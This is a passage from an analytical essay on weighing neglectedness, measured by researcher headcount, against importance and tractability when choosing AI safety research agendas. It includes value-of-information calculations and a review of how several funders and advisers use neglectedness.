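Dividing these scores by N would make the ranking depend mostly on headcount, because the scores differ by a factor of only 4.6 while headcounts differ by a factor of fifty or more. The lowest-rated area with 3 people would score more than twice as high as the highest-rated area with 30. This result comes from the rating scale, on which "strongly agree" doesn't mean five times as important as "strongly disagree". If each extra point on either question stood for a doubling, the top area's S·T would be about 30 times the bottom area's, and if each point stood for a tripling,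 it would be about 220 times.

Another reason not to divide by the headcount is that it would penalise crowded areas twice. Experts answering the tractability question estimate what a fixed sum of money would achieve, so those who think an area is crowded have presumably marked it down already.

The twelve experts also disagreed in their ratings. Their scores for building AI architectures that people can formally verify had a standard deviation of 1.6 points for importance and 1.7 for tractability, on a scale only four points wide. The area ranked 45th, but if the errors in the two averages are independent, a change of one standard error either way would move it to about 24th or 61st. The experts agreed more about monitoring AI agents, where both standard deviations were about 0.7.

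AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting their colleagues' overall views on the relative promise of different agendas. That could mean the field understands its agendas well, or that its members read the same arguments and make the same mistakes. A narrow spread of opinion can therefore understate the uncertainty in S·T. A hundredfold interval may be too wide for two similar agendas and too narrow for a pair as different as interpretability and agent foundations.

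### What learning the count is worth

Whether a newcomer should spend a day finding out how many people work on an agenda depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the choice of agenda from knowing the number before choosing. A share of variance doesn't measure that improvement.

Suppose A is equally likely to have 3 people or 12, and has an S·T of 1. B still has 30 people and an S·T of 4.

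| | A has 3 people | A has 12 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| Choose B | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Learn the count, then choose | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.233 |

Without more information, A is the better choice. Learning the count lets the newcomer switch to B when A turns out to have 12 people, which raises the expected marginal value by 12%, from 0.208 to 0.233.

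Someone about to spend a 2,000-hour working year on one of these agendas could devote up to 214 hours to establishing A's headcount before the search took more time than it was worth. Writing to a few researchers and sorting through their answers might take ten hours, which would be worthwhile for any project longer than about 93 hours, or a little over two weeks.

The answers have to be fairly reliable, however. If the researchers give the wrong one of the two headcounts 10% of the time, the gain halves to 6%. At a 20% error rate the gain disappears, because even after hearing "12" the newcomer would do no better by switching to B. An agenda's lead may also have reasons to understate the figure, to make the agenda look neglected, or to overstate it, to make the agenda look established.

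The gain is as large as 12% because A's headcount has an even chance of exceeding the break-even of 7.5 people. If the headcount could only be 3 or 6, A would be the better choice either way, and learning the true number would add nothing. Hilton stopped counting after two days for a similar reason. With a lognormal headcount centred on 3 and a log spread of 0.70, A has about a 10% chance of exceeding 7.5, and learning the true number adds only 0.8% to expected value. If B's S·T were ten times A's, so that the two agendas tied on their central estimates, learning the true number would add about 15%.

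Variance shares can be a poor guide to what is worth finding out. Suppose A still has 3 or 12 people, and B's S·T still averages 4 but is equally likely to be 0.5 or 7.5. A's headcount then accounts for 21% of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio between the two marginal values. Yet learning the headcount alone raises expected value by 12%, compared with 10% for learning B's S·T alone. Even when B's S·T is high, B is only slightly better than A looks on average, so switching to B gains little. With other numbers, investigating S·T could be the better choice, but writing to four people cannot settle an agenda's importance.

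### How funders and advisers use neglectedness

Several funders of AI safety research look for neglected work, but few seem to do it by dividing by a headcount.

Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for four "underexplored" areas, such as safety among multiple AI systems and technology that connects brains to computers. It excludes general alignment research because many funders already focus on aligning AI systems. Neglectedness therefore determines which areas are eligible, and reviewers then judge proposals mainly on impact, feasibility and the strength of the team. The document does not estimate how many people work in any of the areas or how uncertain the "underexplored" label is. One of the four areas is automating research and forecasting, where an outdated impression of how neglected the work is could easily mislead.

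The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving advanced AI, says that importance, neglectedness and tractability guide its choices, but it defines neglectedness as whether the work is likely to happen anyway. Its *Assessment Criteria* apply this question to each proposal and state that projects with commercial potential are likely to score worse.

Suppose similar work would happen anyway with probability q. Funding the project then achieves a fraction 1 − q of its value. Raising q from 10% to 20% lowers that fraction by a ninth, while raising it from 80% to 90% halves it. Errors in q therefore matter most for work that others are likely to do, unlike errors in 1/N, where N is the headcount, which matter most when hardly anyone is working on the problem. A headcount is some evidence about q but doesn't determine it. Three people with secure jobs may be about to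 finish the project, while thirty people on the same agenda may have no interest in it.

When Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in technical AI safety, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it explains that staff consulted technical advisers and chose areas they thought offered high leverage. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) sorts 21 areas into three levels of priority instead of ranking them individually. Favourites have a star, topics that face a higher bar have a dagger, and the rest are unmarked.

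Michael Dickens, whom the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected projects across AI safety, relied on neglectedness more directly. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens chose to study policy advocacy instead of technical research, primarily because advocacy is "much more neglected", but acknowledged that this rested on an impression of the funding and not a serious estimate. Dickens also compares policy research with policy advocacy, citing an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates three to one. On that figure alone, advocacy is the better choice unless the S·T of research is more than three times that of advocacy. If the ratio could be off by a factor of two, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.

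Dickens also nearly gives a break-even calculation. He supposes a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human values would still be bad for animals, and says that work on this problem gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If value per dollar falls in proportion to funding, the animal work is more cost-effective. In the executive summary, he puts the animal work's share of AI safety resources below 5%, so the share could be four times as large before the advantage disappeared. But the 20% is also a rough guess. If the right figure is 5%, the advantage could disappear even if the funding estimate is correct.

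### Choosing agendas because they are neglected

AE Studio, the company behind the "neglected approaches" agenda, doesn't use headcounts either. In *The neglected approaches approach*, its staff argue that researchers have explored only a small part of the space of possible alignment agendas. If there are 100 unexplored approaches and each independently has a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%. AE Studio still makes this case, and says that the field's talent and funding concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas".

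The calculation supports exploring many approaches, but it doesn't show that any particular neglected approach is better than an established one. Each has a 1% chance of being crucial, and someone would have to pursue all 100 to get the 63% chance that at least one is. The result is also very sensitive to the guess of 1%. If each approach had a 0.1% chance, the 63% would fall to about 10%.

Shallow Review lists 15 FTEs under *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, so one more person would add 6.7%. If those staff divided their time evenly among the ten ideas in the company's post, each idea would have 1.5 FTEs, and one more person working on any one of them would add 67%.

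One commenter on the post remarked that some approaches are neglected for a good reason. A low headcount may mean that researchers looked at an agenda and found it unpromising. If so, an analyst who counts the low headcount in the agenda's favour should also lower its S·T. Otherwise a more accurate count makes the overall estimate worse, because it strengthens the case for an agenda that researchers have deliberately avoided.

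Another commenter argued that assessments of agendas should include the risk of doing harm, and gave the example of training AI on signals from people's brains. If S·T in the three-factor formula can be negative, its logarithm may not exist, and the variance decomposition no longer works. Dividing by a small N also magnifies the harm as much as the benefit. Suppose A does have 3 people, but there is a 40% chance that its S·T is −1 instead of 1. Its expected marginal value is then (0.6 − 0.4)/3 = 0.067, half of B's 0.133. Even with a correct count, B is the better choice whenever A's chance of doing harm is above 30%.

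### Whether precise counts create false confidence

Better counting is worth doing mostly because it takes so little effort. Agenda leads can often correct a figure in a single comment, as happened with Altair agent foundations, and one correction can help everyone who later uses the survey. A similar amount of effort would not settle how important an agenda is. Even if the count causes only a fifth of the uncertainty, that may be the only part anyone can remove this month.

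Critics can reply that a precise count makes the whole estimate look more reliable than it is. If a table lists "4 FTEs, confirmed by the lead" instead of "1 to 10 FTEs", readers may compare agendas to two decimal places, although S·T may still be uncertain by a factor of 100. Readers may also spend their time arguing about the number of people because it is easier to check than a judgement about importance.

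The top promise score, 21.25, comes from three ratings of importance and four of tractability. If one expert had rated the area's importance at 3 instead of 5, its score would have been 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues print the number of ratings beside each score and warn readers to treat the results as directional, but someone who copies only the ranking leaves out both the number of ratings and the warning.

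Publishing break-even counts would avoid some of this. "If B's S·T is four times A's, A is the better choice as long as A has fewer than eight people" is as useful to a donor as a score of 0.33 against 0.13, and it shows the judgement about S·T alongside the count. A reader who thinks B's S·T is only twice A's can see that the break-even rises to 15, and someone who knows agenda A can say whether that many people work on it.
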